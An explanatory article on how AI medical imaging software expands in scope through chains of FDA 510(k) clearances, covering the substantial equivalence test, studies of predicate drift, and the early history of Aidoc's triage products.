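# Scope creep of AI medical devices through incremental regulatory clearances

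## How a device is cleared by comparison with an earlier one

Scope creep in medical device regulation is the growth of what a device or line of devices does through a series of steps that each look small. It is a current concern for software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, heart tracings and tissue slides. A company may start with a product that flags one urgent condition on one kind of scan, and a few years later sell a version that flags a dozen. In the United States, the maker of such software needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and almost always gets it by showing that the new product resembles one already on sale. This is called 510(k) clearance, after the section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act that requires makers to notify the agency before they sell.

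Clearing a device by comparison with an earlier one spares companies from proving the same thing repeatedly. It also allows a line of products to change a great deal without anyone comparing the newest with the oldest. Developers of general-purpose AI models add capabilities release by release too, so the history of these clearances is of some interest outside medicine.

### Risk classes and routes to market

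Congress created the present system in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. Before that, most devices reached patients without any review (Hines, Lurie et al., *Left to Their Own Devices*, 2010). Congress told the FDA to sort devices into three classes, based on how much control is needed for reasonable assurance that they are safe and effective. The definitions here follow the FDA's main guidance, *The 510(k) Program* (2014).

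- Class I devices need only general controls. The maker registers with the agency, lists its product, keeps records and follows good manufacturing practice. Most Class I devices need no review before sale.
- Class II devices need more than that, and the FDA knows enough about them to write special controls for the type. These can include performance standards, patient registries, surveillance after sale, or guidelines on the clinical data a maker must submit.
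- Class III devices support life, matter greatly to health or carry a potentially unreasonable risk, and the FDA does not know enough to write controls that would suffice.

Most radiological imaging devices are in Class II, as Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues note in *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper by FDA staff writing in their own name.

Any type of device that appeared after 28 May 1976 falls into Class III automatically, however harmless it is, and leaves that class only if the FDA reclassifies it or finds it substantially equivalent to a device in a lower class. A successful comparison therefore lets the maker sell the new device and puts it in the same class as the old one, under the same requirements.

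A Class III device normally goes through premarket approval (PMA), in which the maker must show directly, usually with clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective. In the much lighter 510(k) route, the maker notifies the agency at least 90 days before it plans to sell the device and compares it with an earlier device, called the predicate. Hines and colleagues put the average total review time in fiscal 2006 at 54 days for a 510(k) and 283 days for a PMA application. They reported that only 10 to 15% of 510(k) submissions contained any clinical data.

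De Novo classification lies between these two. Congress created it in 1997 for new devices of low or moderate risk that have no predicate. At first a maker could use it only after the FDA had rejected a 510(k), but makers can now apply directly, as Laurent explains in *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (2026). In April 2018 the FDA authorised an early AI example, IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease in adults without a physician looking at the image. A De Novo device can then serve as a predicate, so makers of similar devices can use the 510(k) route.

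Laurent, writing for the software firm IntuitionLabs, counted how many AI devices had taken each route by reading the prefix of every submission number on the FDA's downloadable list on 5 September 2026. Of 1,614 entries, 1,553 (96.2%) had a 510(k) number, 40 (2.5%) a De Novo number and 21 (1.3%) a PMA number. The FDA does not publish this breakdown, but its device centre's log, *CDRH New* (2026), records an update to the list on 4 September, the day before Laurent's count. A separate study in *Cureus* found almost exactly the same share in the list through the end of 2025, with 1,376 of 1,430 devices cleared by 510(k), as AuntMinnie reported in *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

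The total is less certain than the shares. The FDA warns on its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page that the list is not comprehensive, because staff compile it mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms. The list also counts some products more than once. Laurent cites a peer-reviewed review in which 1,016 authorisations between 1995 and 2024 covered 736 unique devices. The rest were further clearances of products already on the list, which is where one would look for scope creep.

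### The equivalence test, step by step

The maker begins by naming a predicate. It may choose a device sold before 28 May 1976 that does not need premarket approval, a device that the FDA has since placed in Class I or II, or a device that received 510(k) clearance. Because a device cleared this way can serve as the predicate for a later one, clearances can form chains.

Reviewers then work through a flowchart, which the Digital Medicine Society reprints as its *510k Decision Making Flowchart*. Suppose a company has software that looks for signs of a perforated bowel on abdominal CT scans and moves suspicious scans up the radiologist's queue. The predicate it names is software that does the same for suspected bleeding in the brain.

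Reviewers must first find that the two devices have the same intended use. FDA's *Recommendations for the Use of Clinical Data in Premarket Notification [510(k)] Submissions* (2023), a draft guidance, defines intended use as the general purpose of a device or its function. Indications for use are narrower and cover the disease or condition that the device will diagnose, treat or prevent, and the patients it is for. Two devices can therefore have different indications and the same intended use. In the invented case, the organ, the disease and the patients all differ, but a reviewer could reasonably say that both programs are meant to reorder a queue that a radiologist will read in full. That argument would be much harder to make if the new program cleared some scans as normal so that no radiologist read them.

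The FDA has a good deal of discretion in these decisions, and Hines and colleagues think it has been too lenient. Their example is ReGen's collagen implant for damaged knee cartilage. The company's randomised trial to support premarket approval showed no benefit on any of its three primary clinical endpoints. ReGen then sought clearance instead, presenting the implant as a surgical mesh and citing hernia and rotator cuff meshes among its predicates. An FDA reviewer pointed out that none of those meshes goes into a weight-bearing joint. The FDA refused the submission twice and cleared it on the third attempt, in December 2008. Nine months later it published a report that criticised its own handling of the case and described intense pressure from the company and its supporters in Congress.

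Once the intended use matches, reviewers compare the technology. If the technological characteristics are also the same, the devices are equivalent and the review can end. A significant change in materials, design, energy source or other features counts as a difference, but it does not by itself prevent clearance. Reviewers then consider whether the difference raises different questions of safety and effectiveness, meaning significant concerns that did not apply to the predicate at all. The bowel program may use a different neural network and different training data from the brain program, but anyone assessing either one would want to know how many true cases it misses, how many false alarms it gives and how fast it sends alerts, even though the answers can differ a lot.

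The FDA sometimes rejects a maker's comparison. Neuronetics named electroconvulsive therapy as the predicate for its magnetic stimulator for depression, although the stimulator applies a magnetic field to part of the brain and electroconvulsive therapy uses an electric current to induce a seizure. The FDA found the two not substantially equivalent, and Neuronetics then reached the market through the De Novo pathway.

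Reviewers decide whether the maker's test methods are acceptable and whether the results show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The two devices do not need an identical balance of benefit and risk. Laboratory tests are often enough, and the FDA holds that demanding clinical data in such cases would breach its statutory duty to use the least burdensome means. The 2023 draft describes four situations where clinical data may be necessary: the indications differ from the predicate's, the technology differs, non-clinical tests cannot show equivalence, or someone has found a new or increased risk in the predicate.

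Bierman and Buenafe's *Medical Device Update*, a lawyers' note on the 2014 guidance, explains that the FDA also rejects "split predicates" and limits the use of several predicates together. In a split predicate, a maker takes the intended use from one earlier device and the technology from another, so that no single earlier device resembles the new one in both respects. The rule stops a maker from combining two devices this way in one submission, but not from reaching the same result through two submissions in a row.

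### Device types, indications and changes

The FDA defines types of device in its regulations and identifies them with three-letter product codes. Much of the radiology software in dispute falls under four types, which AuntMinnie listed in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

| Type of software | What it does | Regulation (21 CFR) | Product codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage and notification (CADt) | Moves urgent scans up the queue | 892.2080 | QAS, QFM |
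| Medical image analysers, including detection software (CADe) | Mark suspicious spots | 892.2070 | MYN |
| Diagnosis of lesions suspicious for cancer (CADx) | Characterises a finding | 892.2060 | POK |
| Detection and diagnosis (CADe/x) | Marks and characterises | 892.2090 | QBS, QDQ |

Every later device of a Class II type must resemble a predicate and also meet the special controls for that type, however much it differs from the first device. The FDA created the combined detection and diagnosis type through De Novo, with special controls, and PolicyRisk's *FDA Gives Radiology Detection Software a Regulatory Middle Ground* notes that the first device could then serve as a predicate.

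The device types are broad enough that triage software can flag findings as different as a brain bleed and a perforated bowel. Much therefore depends on how specific a claim the maker wants to put on the label. FDA's *General/Specific Intended Use* (1998) ranks diagnostic claims from least to most specific. A bare measurement, such as an image or a heart rate, ranks lowest, followed by claims about a particular population or part of the body, claims about clinical use, such as diagnosis or screening, and claims to improve patients' outcomes.

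Two FDA decisions about ultrasound machines show where the line fell in practice. Both machines had clearance for the general evaluation of soft tissue. One maker wanted to add that its device could discriminate small parts such as tendons and nerves, and the FDA found that equivalent because the claim only described finer anatomical detail. The other wanted to say that its device helped tell benign breast lesions from malignant ones. The FDA refused because a false negative could lead a woman to postpone a biopsy, a risk far greater than any in general ultrasound. The machines may have been much alike, but the second claim changed what a doctor would do with the image.

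In such cases, the agency considers factors including new risks, the effect on public health, how much doctors already know about the specific use, and whether the measures suited to the general use also suit the specific one. It declined to turn these factors into a bright-line rule, saying that a rule would stop its reviewers from taking account of public health. That choice is defensible, and it leaves reviewers to judge each submission individually.

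A company that already has clearance needs a new 510(k) for a significant change in its device's design, components, method of manufacture or intended use. The FDA lets the company first use a risk-based assessment to judge whether a new submission is likely to be necessary. If the company decides against one, it keeps its reasoning in its own files. It can also get the FDA to authorise a plan of future changes in advance, known as a predetermined change control plan. The law firm Hogan Lovells reads the FDA's guidance as leaving some room even for changes to the label, so that adding a patient population with similar demographics and risk may not need a new submission. If a company promotes a more specific use without changing the indications on the label, the firm thinks a new submission is even less likely to be necessary. The FDA need not agree with this advice to industry, but it does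 mean that some widening of use never appears in the clearance database.

### Likeness and safety

The test compares one device with another, so whether clearance amounts to a finding of safety depends on the other device. The US Supreme Court considered this question in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after the lead of her Medtronic pacemaker failed. The FDA had cleared the lead by 510(k) in 1982, and Medtronic argued that federal regulation of the device barred her from suing under state law. The Court disagreed. It accepted that the 510(k) process was concerned with equivalence and not with safety, and noted that an average 510(k) review took 20 hours, compared with 1,200 hours for a premarket approval. Many predicates dated from before 1976, and the FDA had never reviewed those for safety. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court ruled for Medtronic because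 the device in that case had premarket approval, for which the FDA had reviewed its safety.

The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, reached a similar view in a 2011 report that the FDA had commissioned. Its committee concluded that clearance did not generally establish that a device was safe and effective, and could not do so while the standard remained equivalence to an earlier device. The committee did not claim that the devices on the market were generally unsafe. It recommended that Congress replace the programme with a new framework covering devices before and after sale, but the FDA kept the existing programme.

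Defenders of the 510(k) make a fair case. The lead in *Lohr* was cleared in 1982, before Congress wrote the test into statute in 1990 and required a device with different technology to be as safe and effective as its predicate. In *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, Shapiro calls the comparison the right approach for most devices and stresses that the new device must be at least as safe and effective as the old one. On this view, a device substantially equivalent to a safe predicate should also be safe. The old complaint about unreviewed predicates also has less force for types like detection and diagnosis software, where the FDA directly examined the first device through the De Novo process. The remaining concern is how much the review of the first device can show about the tenth in a chain of comparisons.

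Clearing hardware by comparison with an earlier device can harm patients. *FDA Issues Guidance on Substantial Equivalence*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, cites metal-on-metal hip implants, where a failure to appreciate the differences between successive versions had disastrous effects on patients.

Delfino and colleagues explain why the FDA does not require a clinical study for each thing a device might do, at least for scanners and image-processing software with general indications. Doctors use one CT or MRI image for many purposes. Testing how well an image serves a single task means recruiting expert readers and establishing the right answer for each case, and the result may not carry over to other tasks, so testing all of them quickly becomes infeasible. The agency also wants to hold similar products to consistent requirements, and it considers a study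 for every task more burdensome than necessary. It accepts laboratory measurements and overall ratings of image quality instead. A maker that wants a specific claim can supply data for that task and have its indications updated.

The same paper contains good evidence of what this approach can miss. In a study by Jensen and colleagues, three readers compared standard CT images with low-dose images that AI had reconstructed. They rated the AI images slightly higher for quality (3.6 against 3.4 out of 5), but found only 136 of 161 liver metastases with them, compared with 159 with the standard images. The study changed the dose and the software together, so it cannot show how much of the loss was due to the AI. Still, a reviewer who saw only the quality ratings would have preferred the images on which readers missed more tumours. Delfino and colleagues acknowledge that review before sale cannot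 anticipate every use of a device.

### Predicate creep and other forms of scope creep

Predicate creep occurs when each device in a chain is cleared as equivalent to an earlier one, its predicate, and the chain moves further and further from the first device. Hines and colleagues illustrate it with three products. In 1995 the FDA cleared the Remedi HS Drug Profiling System, a kit that uses an algorithm to test for illicit drugs. In 2005 it cleared software for the BioPlex 2200, with the drug kit as the predicate. The software helps to diagnose autoimmune disorders by matching a patient's results to a database of blood samples from people with such disorders. In 2008 the FDA cleared the Pathwork Tissue of Origin Test, with the autoimmune software as the predicate. The test compares the RNA of a tumour that has spread from an unknown place with the patterns of 15 common tumours.

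All three devices use a computer program to compare a sample with stored data, and that similarity linked a drug screen to a cancer test through a chain of clearances. The consequences of a wrong result for the patient changed completely along the way. Each comparison may have been reasonable when a reviewer made it, but A can resemble B and B resemble C while A and C have little in common. FDA reviewers compare a new device with the predicate its maker has named, and the statute does not require them to compare it with the first device in the chain.

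One chain proves that this can happen, but it is weak evidence of how often it does. Hines and colleagues, who worked at Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that wanted tighter rules, state that they picked their cases to illustrate weaknesses and could not estimate how common those weaknesses were. Researchers have since used clearance records to measure drift among AI devices.

Predicate creep is only one way scope grows, and the others require different evidence. In the case above, different makers built on one another's clearances, so no single company had to justify the full change from the first device to the last. Anyone can reconstruct such a chain afterwards where the public summaries name the predicates.

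A single maker can also widen its own product line. The company a2z Radiology AI had clearance for triage software covering seven findings on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. In September 2026 it announced clearance of a second product for ten findings, Imaging Technology News reported in *a2z Radiology AI Expands Abdomen-Pelvis CT Triage Portfolio* (2026). It followed two months later with a third, for nine findings that include a collapsed lung and a fractured tailbone, according to Hall (2026) in *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*. The FDA sees each of these additions, and in April 2026 it refused a petition to exempt software of this kind from some clearance submissions, Becker's Hospital Review reported in *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. But reviewers may not see the combined effect on how radiologists work once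 one company's software is sorting their queue for dozens of conditions.

A device's use can also expand without a new clearance. Doctors may lawfully use a cleared device for a purpose that its label does not mention, and a hospital may come to treat a scan as normal because a triage tool did not flag it. When a device's indications are general, a doctor can stay within the label and still rely on the device for a task that nobody has tested. Clearance records don't cover these practices, so finding out how common they are requires studying how hospitals use the devices.

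## What clearance records show about chains of AI devices

Researchers trace a chain of clearances by following each predicate's submission number from one public FDA summary to the next until no more files are available. Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, did this for 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. The meshes typically cited one predicate each, but they had a median of 33 ancestors over about seven generations, and one had 165. Zargar and Carr could not trace the chain past 128 of the 771 predicates, mostly because the FDA's database had no summary for them.

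AI devices have shorter histories and better documentation, and several groups have traced them since 2023. Their estimates of how often a device differs from its predicate range from 4% to 30%, largely because the groups define a difference in different ways.

### Predicates without AI

Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, studied the AI devices that the FDA cleared from 2019 to 2021. They mapped each device's predicates, compared the tasks along the chain and looked for recalls. More than a third of the devices had a predicate without AI. The longest gaps since the last AI device in a chain went back to 2001 in haematology and radiology, and to 2008 in cardiology. Tasks changed often along radiology chains, which the researchers considered a safety concern. They wanted the FDA to give more weight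 to the distinctive features of AI when it judges whether two devices are equivalent.

A trained network can lose accuracy on scans from a machine that was missing from its training data. A predicate that applies hand-written rules gives reviewers no baseline for that kind of failure. They can still ask the maker to test for it, but they have to think to ask.

The proportion had hardly changed by 2024. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, read the summaries of all 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised that year. Of the 159 that went through 510(k), 155 had an identifiable primary predicate. These devices cited 141 different predicates, of which 91 (64.5%) used AI. Fourteen predicates were each cited by two devices. Counted by device, 53 of the 155 (34%) relied on a predicate without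 AI. The true share may be slightly lower, because the researchers counted a predicate as AI only if it appeared on the FDA's list of AI devices, which is incomplete.

In the same study, the median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years when the new device cited it. For predicates with AI, the median was 1.9 years. At that pace, a chain could add four or five links in a decade. Most devices (81%) relied on a single predicate.

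Almarie and colleagues found that few devices shared a predicate, but they looked at only one year's clearances. If one new device cited the same predicate each year for five years, a one-year sample would never show that predicate as shared. They also traced predicates back only one generation, so their figures don't measure how far a chain has moved from its start.

### From broken bones to breast cancer

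In *Beyond the Black Box*, Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024) traced by hand the 98 radiology devices for triage, detection and diagnosis that the FDA had cleared by October 2023, following each one back to its original ancestor. Then they compared each device's clinical function with that of the predicate it named. They left out 200 other radiology programs that manage or process images.

The chain of clearances for software that both detects and diagnoses starts with OsteoDetect, which the FDA authorised through De Novo in 2018 to find suspected fractures. Three devices cited it directly as their predicate. One also detects fractures, but the other two, Transpara and PowerLook Tomo Detection, detect breast cancer. Later makers of breast software mostly cited Transpara, as did a maker of prostate software. On another branch, a fracture detector became the predicate for software that detects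 a collapsed lung.

The chain of software that only diagnoses starts with QuantX, a De Novo device for breast lesions. Devices that cited QuantX as a predicate covered lung nodules and prostate lesions. EchoGo Pro, one generation later, looks for coronary artery disease on heart ultrasound, while its predicate, Koios DS for Breast, looks for breast lesions on ultrasound.

Youssef and colleagues found that 6 of the 8 diagnostic devices differed in clinical function from the predicate they named, as did 4 of the 17 devices that combine detection with diagnosis (their discussion gives the total as 18). The figure of 4 out of 17 understates the drift because it compares each device only with its immediate predicate. A breast cancer detector that cites Transpara has the same function as its predicate, although Transpara itself had cited OsteoDetect, a fracture detector. Only four of the 17 devices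 still looked for fractures. Once one reviewer had accepted the change from fractures to breast cancer, later devices on that branch did not have to justify it again.

The FDA could fairly answer that it made these categories broad on purpose. The QuantX category covers any lesion suspicious for cancer, in any organ and on any kind of scan, and Youssef and colleagues accept that the clearances may well meet the FDA's definition of equivalence. A reviewer can also accept a fracture detector as a predicate without believing that software that works on wrists will work on breasts. The predicate determines the category and the controls that apply, and the maker then tests its software on breast images.

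It is hard for outsiders to judge how good those tests were. In 56 of the 98 summaries, the makers did not explain how they had established the right answer for each test image. In another 27 they cited expert judgement without giving the experts' qualifications, and they relied on biopsies in only seven. Youssef and colleagues found peer-reviewed evaluations of only 13 devices, and two of those evaluations were randomised trials. None of the makers had published their instructions to the people who labelled the images.

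The same study reports no mismatches among the 67 triage devices. This is surprising because all of them descend from ContaCT, a De Novo device that alerts a specialist to a suspected blocked artery in the brain, and only 31 of the 67 analyze brain scans. The study seems to have defined the function of a triage device as moving a scan up the queue, whatever the scan might contain, while defining the function of detection and diagnosis devices by disease. Applying the stricter, disease-based rule throughout would have produced considerably more mismatches.

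### Counting across the whole list

Reading summaries by hand takes months, and the results go out of date quickly. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, used OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 to identify how the devices in 1,227 FDA summaries differed from their primary predicates. The model identified a new body part, or a much wider range of body parts, in 16% of the summaries, and a change in intended use, indications, condition or patients in 30%.

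To check the model, two data scientists and two regulatory experts labelled 78 of the summaries. The model agreed with them 83% of the time on body parts and 70% of the time on intended use. If roughly 16% of devices have a new body part and roughly 30% have a new intended use, a program that always answered "no change" would be right about 84% of the time on body parts and 70% on intended use. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether the model finds the changes that matter here. A plain keyword search did slightly better than the model on body parts, at 88%. On the 11 summaries that both human experts labelled, their answers matched about 86% of the time.

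The largest count comes from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps software makers get FDA clearance. Shrestha (2026), in *How Far Can a 510(k) Predicate Stretch?*, used the firm's database of 1,457 AI records as of 8 August 2026. The firm has a commercial reason to tell makers that a predicate can support clearance of a quite different device, and the article advises them on how to exploit this. Shrestha links the examples to public records, though, so anyone can check them.

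A week later, the firm compared body regions across 1,483 records. It extracted the main anatomical target of every AI clearance and every predicate, then sorted the targets into eleven regions. Among the 1,267 clearances that allowed a comparison, 85, or about one in 15, had a predicate for a different region. Including devices that widened or narrowed their scope across several regions raises the number to 173. Neither figure includes moves between organs within one region, which Shrestha expects to be far more numerous.

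For the type of image, Shrestha counted 95 changes:

- 35 devices replaced the predicate's imaging type with another, as when lung CT software cited mammography software.
- 27 added a type to the one the predicate used, most often by combining CT and MRI.
- 16 changed type while citing a De Novo device.
- 17 were monitors and wearables that took their signal from a different source.

Another 60 devices had a different category of intended use from their predicates. In 17 of these cases, the predicate was software that only took measurements, and the new device was typically for detection or diagnosis. There were also 34 changes of setting, mostly from specialist clinics towards the home. In one, the predicate for an app that reads test strips through a phone's camera was a desktop urine analyser used in a laboratory.

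The studies are easier to compare side by side. The percentages for Youssef and colleagues and for Shrestha follow from their counts.

| Source | Devices examined | What counted as a change from the predicate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youssef and colleagues | 98 triage, detection and diagnosis devices | Different clinical function | 10 (10%) |
| Li and colleagues | 1,227 summaries | New or much wider range of body parts | 16% |
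| Li and colleagues | 1,227 summaries | New intended use, indications, condition or patients | 30% |
| Shrestha | 1,267 comparable clearances | Main target in a different body region | 85 (7%) |
| Shrestha | 1,267 comparable clearances | The same, or a wider or narrower set of regions | 173 (14%) |
| Shrestha | 1,457 records | Different category of intended use | 60 (4%) |

The two large counts give similar figures for body parts (14% and 16%) once they use similar definitions. This mildly supports both, since one relied on a general language model and the other on a consultancy's own database. Their figures for intended use differ widely because Li and colleagues included any new disease or patient group, while Shrestha looked for a change in what the software does, such as from measuring to diagnosing.

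### Product codes as a warning sign

The FDA's product codes might offer a way around these disagreements. In *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023) rely on the fact that devices under one product code share an intended use and a technology. If a new device has a different code from its predicate, its intended use or technology may have changed, and a researcher can spot the change of code without comparing the two technical files.

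Lefkovich and Rothenberg tried the method on the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot without AI that the FDA cleared in 2009. Its ancestry contains 50 distinct devices under 15 product codes, including single-purpose tools such as forceps, freezing probes and a microwave system for destroying tissue. The robot combines the functions of several separate lines of such tools. They noticed that most of the big jumps had come through devices that cited several predicates, rather than through the split predicates that the FDA rejects. They also pointed out that a company could exploit the process by seeking clearance for an intermediate device mainly so that its next, more ambitious product had something to cite.

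They admit that they did not establish whether a change of code reflected a new technology or an administrative need. In Shrestha's count of AI devices, 349 citations link devices with different product codes, but 150 of these only reflect the FDA's move of image-processing software from an old code, LLZ, to a new one, QIH. If every code change had been treated as a warning, more than two in five would have been false alarms.

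The method also misses real changes. The code QIH covers both CoLumbo, which measures the lumbar spine on MRI scans, and Follicle Clarity, which counts ovarian follicles on ultrasound. A maker could move between tasks as different as these without a change in product code. Product codes are useful for deciding which chains to read first, but not as a substitute for reading them.

### New organs and new kinds of claim

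Shrestha draws a conclusion that cuts against the usual account of predicate creep. The FDA does hold a line, on this view, but it separates one kind of claim from another and pays much less attention to organs and scanners. The evidence is a set of five De Novo devices that opened new categories:

- ContaCT alerts a specialist to an urgent scan.
- QuantX helps a radiologist characterise a lesion.
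- Caption Guidance coaches the person who is taking an ultrasound.
- IDx-DR finds diabetic eye disease without a physician.
- ArteraAI Prostate predicts the course of prostate cancer.

The devices that went through De Novo each introduced a type of claim that no cleared device had made before in any part of the body. According to Shrestha, their body region, imaging type, product code or setting was never the reason they needed De Novo. All 85 devices that changed body region and all 35 that changed imaging type were cleared through 510(k). A maker can therefore argue for using 510(k) if any cleared device makes the same type of claim, even for a different organ.

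The FDA requires very different evidence under the 510(k) and De Novo routes. Manufacturers that moved a device to a new body region usually had to show how the software performed by itself on images of that region, and Shrestha reports that the FDA did not ask any of them for data on patients' outcomes. The FDA asked for much more in 2026 when it authorised DeepView, an AI system that predicts which burns will not heal within 21 days. The requirements, listed in Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), included accuracy in subgroups of patients and evidence that clinicians assess burns better with the system than without it. De Novo review is also slower. Almarie and colleagues found that the median in 2024 was 372 days, compared with 151 for a 510(k).

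Once a company has gone through De Novo, later clearances become much easier. The FDA authorised ArteraAI Prostate through De Novo in July 2025, after a review that required evidence linked to patients' outcomes. Ten months later it cleared ArteraAI Breast by 510(k), with the prostate product as the predicate. The breast product still had to meet the special controls for this device type, but the FDA considered only once, for prostate cancer, whether software should make this kind of prediction.

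If Shrestha is right, the changes that matter most to patients, such as software that diagnoses alone or predicts who will fare badly, got a fresh examination when they first appeared. In that respect, the record is better than one would guess from the drug-screening kit that became an ancestor of a cancer test.

But the five examples are a weak test of the rule because each device created a category, and such devices nearly always make a new kind of claim. A stronger test would check, for every De Novo device, whether something similar already existed elsewhere. Almarie and colleagues list the nine from 2024, and most seem to fit the rule, including a risk score for sepsis and a device that assesses skin lesions for cancer. A retinal scanner for home use fits less neatly, because eye clinics had used such scanners for years and much of the novelty lay in the setting. Shrestha concedes that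 the first consumer device in each category went through De Novo, giving Apple's electrocardiogram feature as an example, so setting does seem to matter sometimes.

The records also contain only successful submissions. They leave out makers that cited a predicate for a different organ and were refused, and makers that FDA staff dissuaded from trying. The 85 crossings show that a device can get 510(k) clearance despite a change of body region, but not how often such attempts fail.

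Shrestha turns the finding into a scoring scheme for makers. A proposed device gets up to 100 points for its distance from the best available predicate. Up to 45 points depend on what the software's output is, how independently it acts and what a doctor decides with it, while a new body region adds at most ten. Shrestha's consultancy chose the weights itself. Above 65 points, Shrestha advises the maker to accept De Novo or to seek two successive clearances, as the ultrasound company Clarius did in moving from the bladder to the prostate. Lefkovich and Rothenberg had described the two-step tactic as a possibility three years earlier.

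### Checking the examples

A few of Shrestha's examples can be compared with the FDA's records, most of which Innolitics reproduces on its own sites. Shrestha describes Transpara as a mammography device whose predicate reads wrist X-rays, and Youssef and colleagues independently traced the same link by hand.

The records also support Shrestha's account of BriefCase, a triage program from Aidoc. Shrestha says it relied on ContaCT even though ContaCT reads CT scans with contrast dye and BriefCase reads scans without it. The Innolitics copy of the record confirms that BriefCase flags suspected bleeding on head CT without contrast, and that the FDA cleared it on 1 August 2018, less than six months after ContaCT. The wording of ContaCT's intended use helps explain how this was possible. According to its Innolitics entry, the software looks for signs of "a pre-specified clinical condition" and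 notifies a specialist. The statement describes a function without naming a condition, so the makers of later triage software could supply their own.

Follicle Clarity is a less clear case. Shrestha presents it as ovarian software with a cardiac predicate, and according to Innolitics it does count and measure ovarian follicles. But another Innolitics page shows that the record also cites GE's Voluson ultrasound machines. The heart software may have been the precedent for measuring a structure automatically, and the ultrasound machines a precedent closer to the setting where Follicle Clarity is used. In 2024, 29 of the 155 devices that Almarie and colleagues traced cited more than one predicate, and 50 cited further reference devices to support a comparison of technology. Counting only the most distant citation will make such devices look more unusual than they are.

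One entry in Shrestha's table appears to be wrong. The table lists five moves from the brain to the spine, and two of them are versions of CoLumbo. The 2022 version measures the lumbar spine, according to its Innolitics record, and Shrestha reports that its predicate measured the brain. The 2024 version made no such move, because its file at the FDA (2024) names the 2022 version as the predicate, and both versions handle the same part of the body. However, the maker's comparison table has a different submission number above the column for the older version. If that number belongs to the brain software, perhaps left over from the 2022 paperwork, a program that collects numbers from summaries would have recorded the brain software as the 2024 version's predicate by mistake. One error barely changes a total of 85, but others may have gone unnoticed.

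None of these counts would capture how CoLumbo changed. The older version offered eight measurements, according to the maker's list, and the newer one offers 21. The older version also excluded patients with scoliosis or fractures, whose spines are harder to measure, and the newer one accepts them. The body part, imaging type, product code and kind of claim all stayed the same. The maker described the two versions as "highly similar", and the FDA agreed that they were equivalent.

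### What the summaries leave out

Researchers who read the same summaries sometimes describe the same device differently. Li and colleagues describe AI Platform 2.0 as software for the heart and lungs, while Almarie and colleagues list it as a tool that predicts the risk of prostate cancer. Almarie and colleagues also mistakenly describe CoLumbo as a tool for assessing colon polyps, perhaps because of its name. These errors do not affect their figures on predicates, which depend on submission numbers rather than descriptions, but they would matter a great deal in a study of how tasks change.

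Other disagreements involve judgement. Youssef and colleagues treat Brainomix 360 e-ASPECTS, a program that analyses CT scans of the brain, as a detector of bleeding that moved away from a predicate for cancer, which a critic of the 510(k) would count as creep. Shrestha classes the same clearance as a step down from diagnosis to measurement, and on this reading the maker made its claim more modest.

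The FDA also warns that the summaries leave out most of the information that a maker may submit. Li and colleagues calculated that the summaries average about 11 pages, while a full submission often runs to hundreds. Youssef and colleagues found no account of the right answers in 56 summaries, but the FDA's reviewers may have seen much more than the makers disclosed there. Without the full submissions, nobody outside the agency can tell whether a test was weak or the maker just didn't describe it.

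A changed task also does not prove harm. Muehlematter and colleagues found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI part of a device, despite the frequent task changes in radiology. Lefkovich and Rothenberg say that their method detects creep, not danger, and that a device far removed from its ancestors can still be safe if they were safe and its maker took precautions. The system is meant to allow some drift, because a rule that permitted only identical copies would stop all improvement.

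Li and colleagues measured how soon each AI device had its first report of a malfunction, injury or death in the FDA's database, and compared devices that had changed from their predicates with those that had not. Devices cleared for a new body part had a first report at 1.43 times the rate of the others, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.68 to 3.00, so the data fit a lower rate as well as a much higher one. For a changed intended use, the ratio was 0.83, with an interval from 0.42 to 1.60. Errors in the data the model extracted from the summaries would tend to hide any real effect, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. The FDA's reports are also incomplete. If triage software fails to flag a bleed and the radiologist finds it an hour later in the normal queue, the hospital may not consider it a device fault, and so may not report it.

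## Product histories: from one finding to many

Reading the files of a single product line in order gives a better idea of what information reviewers had for each change than counts of changed organs and scan types do. Few product lines are as long or as well documented as that of Aidoc, an Israeli company whose triage software began with bleeding in the brain and now covers more than twenty findings. Aidoc writes a public summary of each submission, which the FDA publishes with its decision.

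### From the brain to the ribs

Aidoc's regulatory lineage starts with a competitor's product, Viz.ai's ContaCT, an alert for blocked brain arteries that the FDA authorised through the De Novo pathway in February 2018. In testing, ContaCT flagged 87% of scans with a blockage (its sensitivity) and left alone 89% of scans without one (its specificity).

When Aidoc cited ContaCT as the predicate for BriefCase, its alert for brain bleeds, it wrote that the indications "differ slightly", according to the Innolitics copy of the file. That understates the difference. ContaCT detects blocked arteries, which call for the opposite treatment, and a drug that dissolves clots can make a bleed fatal. The programs also alert different people. ContaCT messages a specialist outside the normal reading routine, while BriefCase shows a pop-up on a radiologist's desktop. Their shared function is to flag a scan,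 show a low-quality preview that doctors may not use for diagnosis, and leave the scan in the queue for a full reading.

The reviewers saw results on 198 stored scans from three sites. BriefCase flagged 93.6% of the scans with bleeds and did not flag 92.3% of the others, against a goal of 80% for each. For 59 of the bleeds, Aidoc also compared the average time to an alert (4.5 minutes) with the average time before a radiologist opened the scan (73 minutes). The difference is the time an alert could save if the radiologist acted on it at once. Aidoc did not time radiologists using the software.

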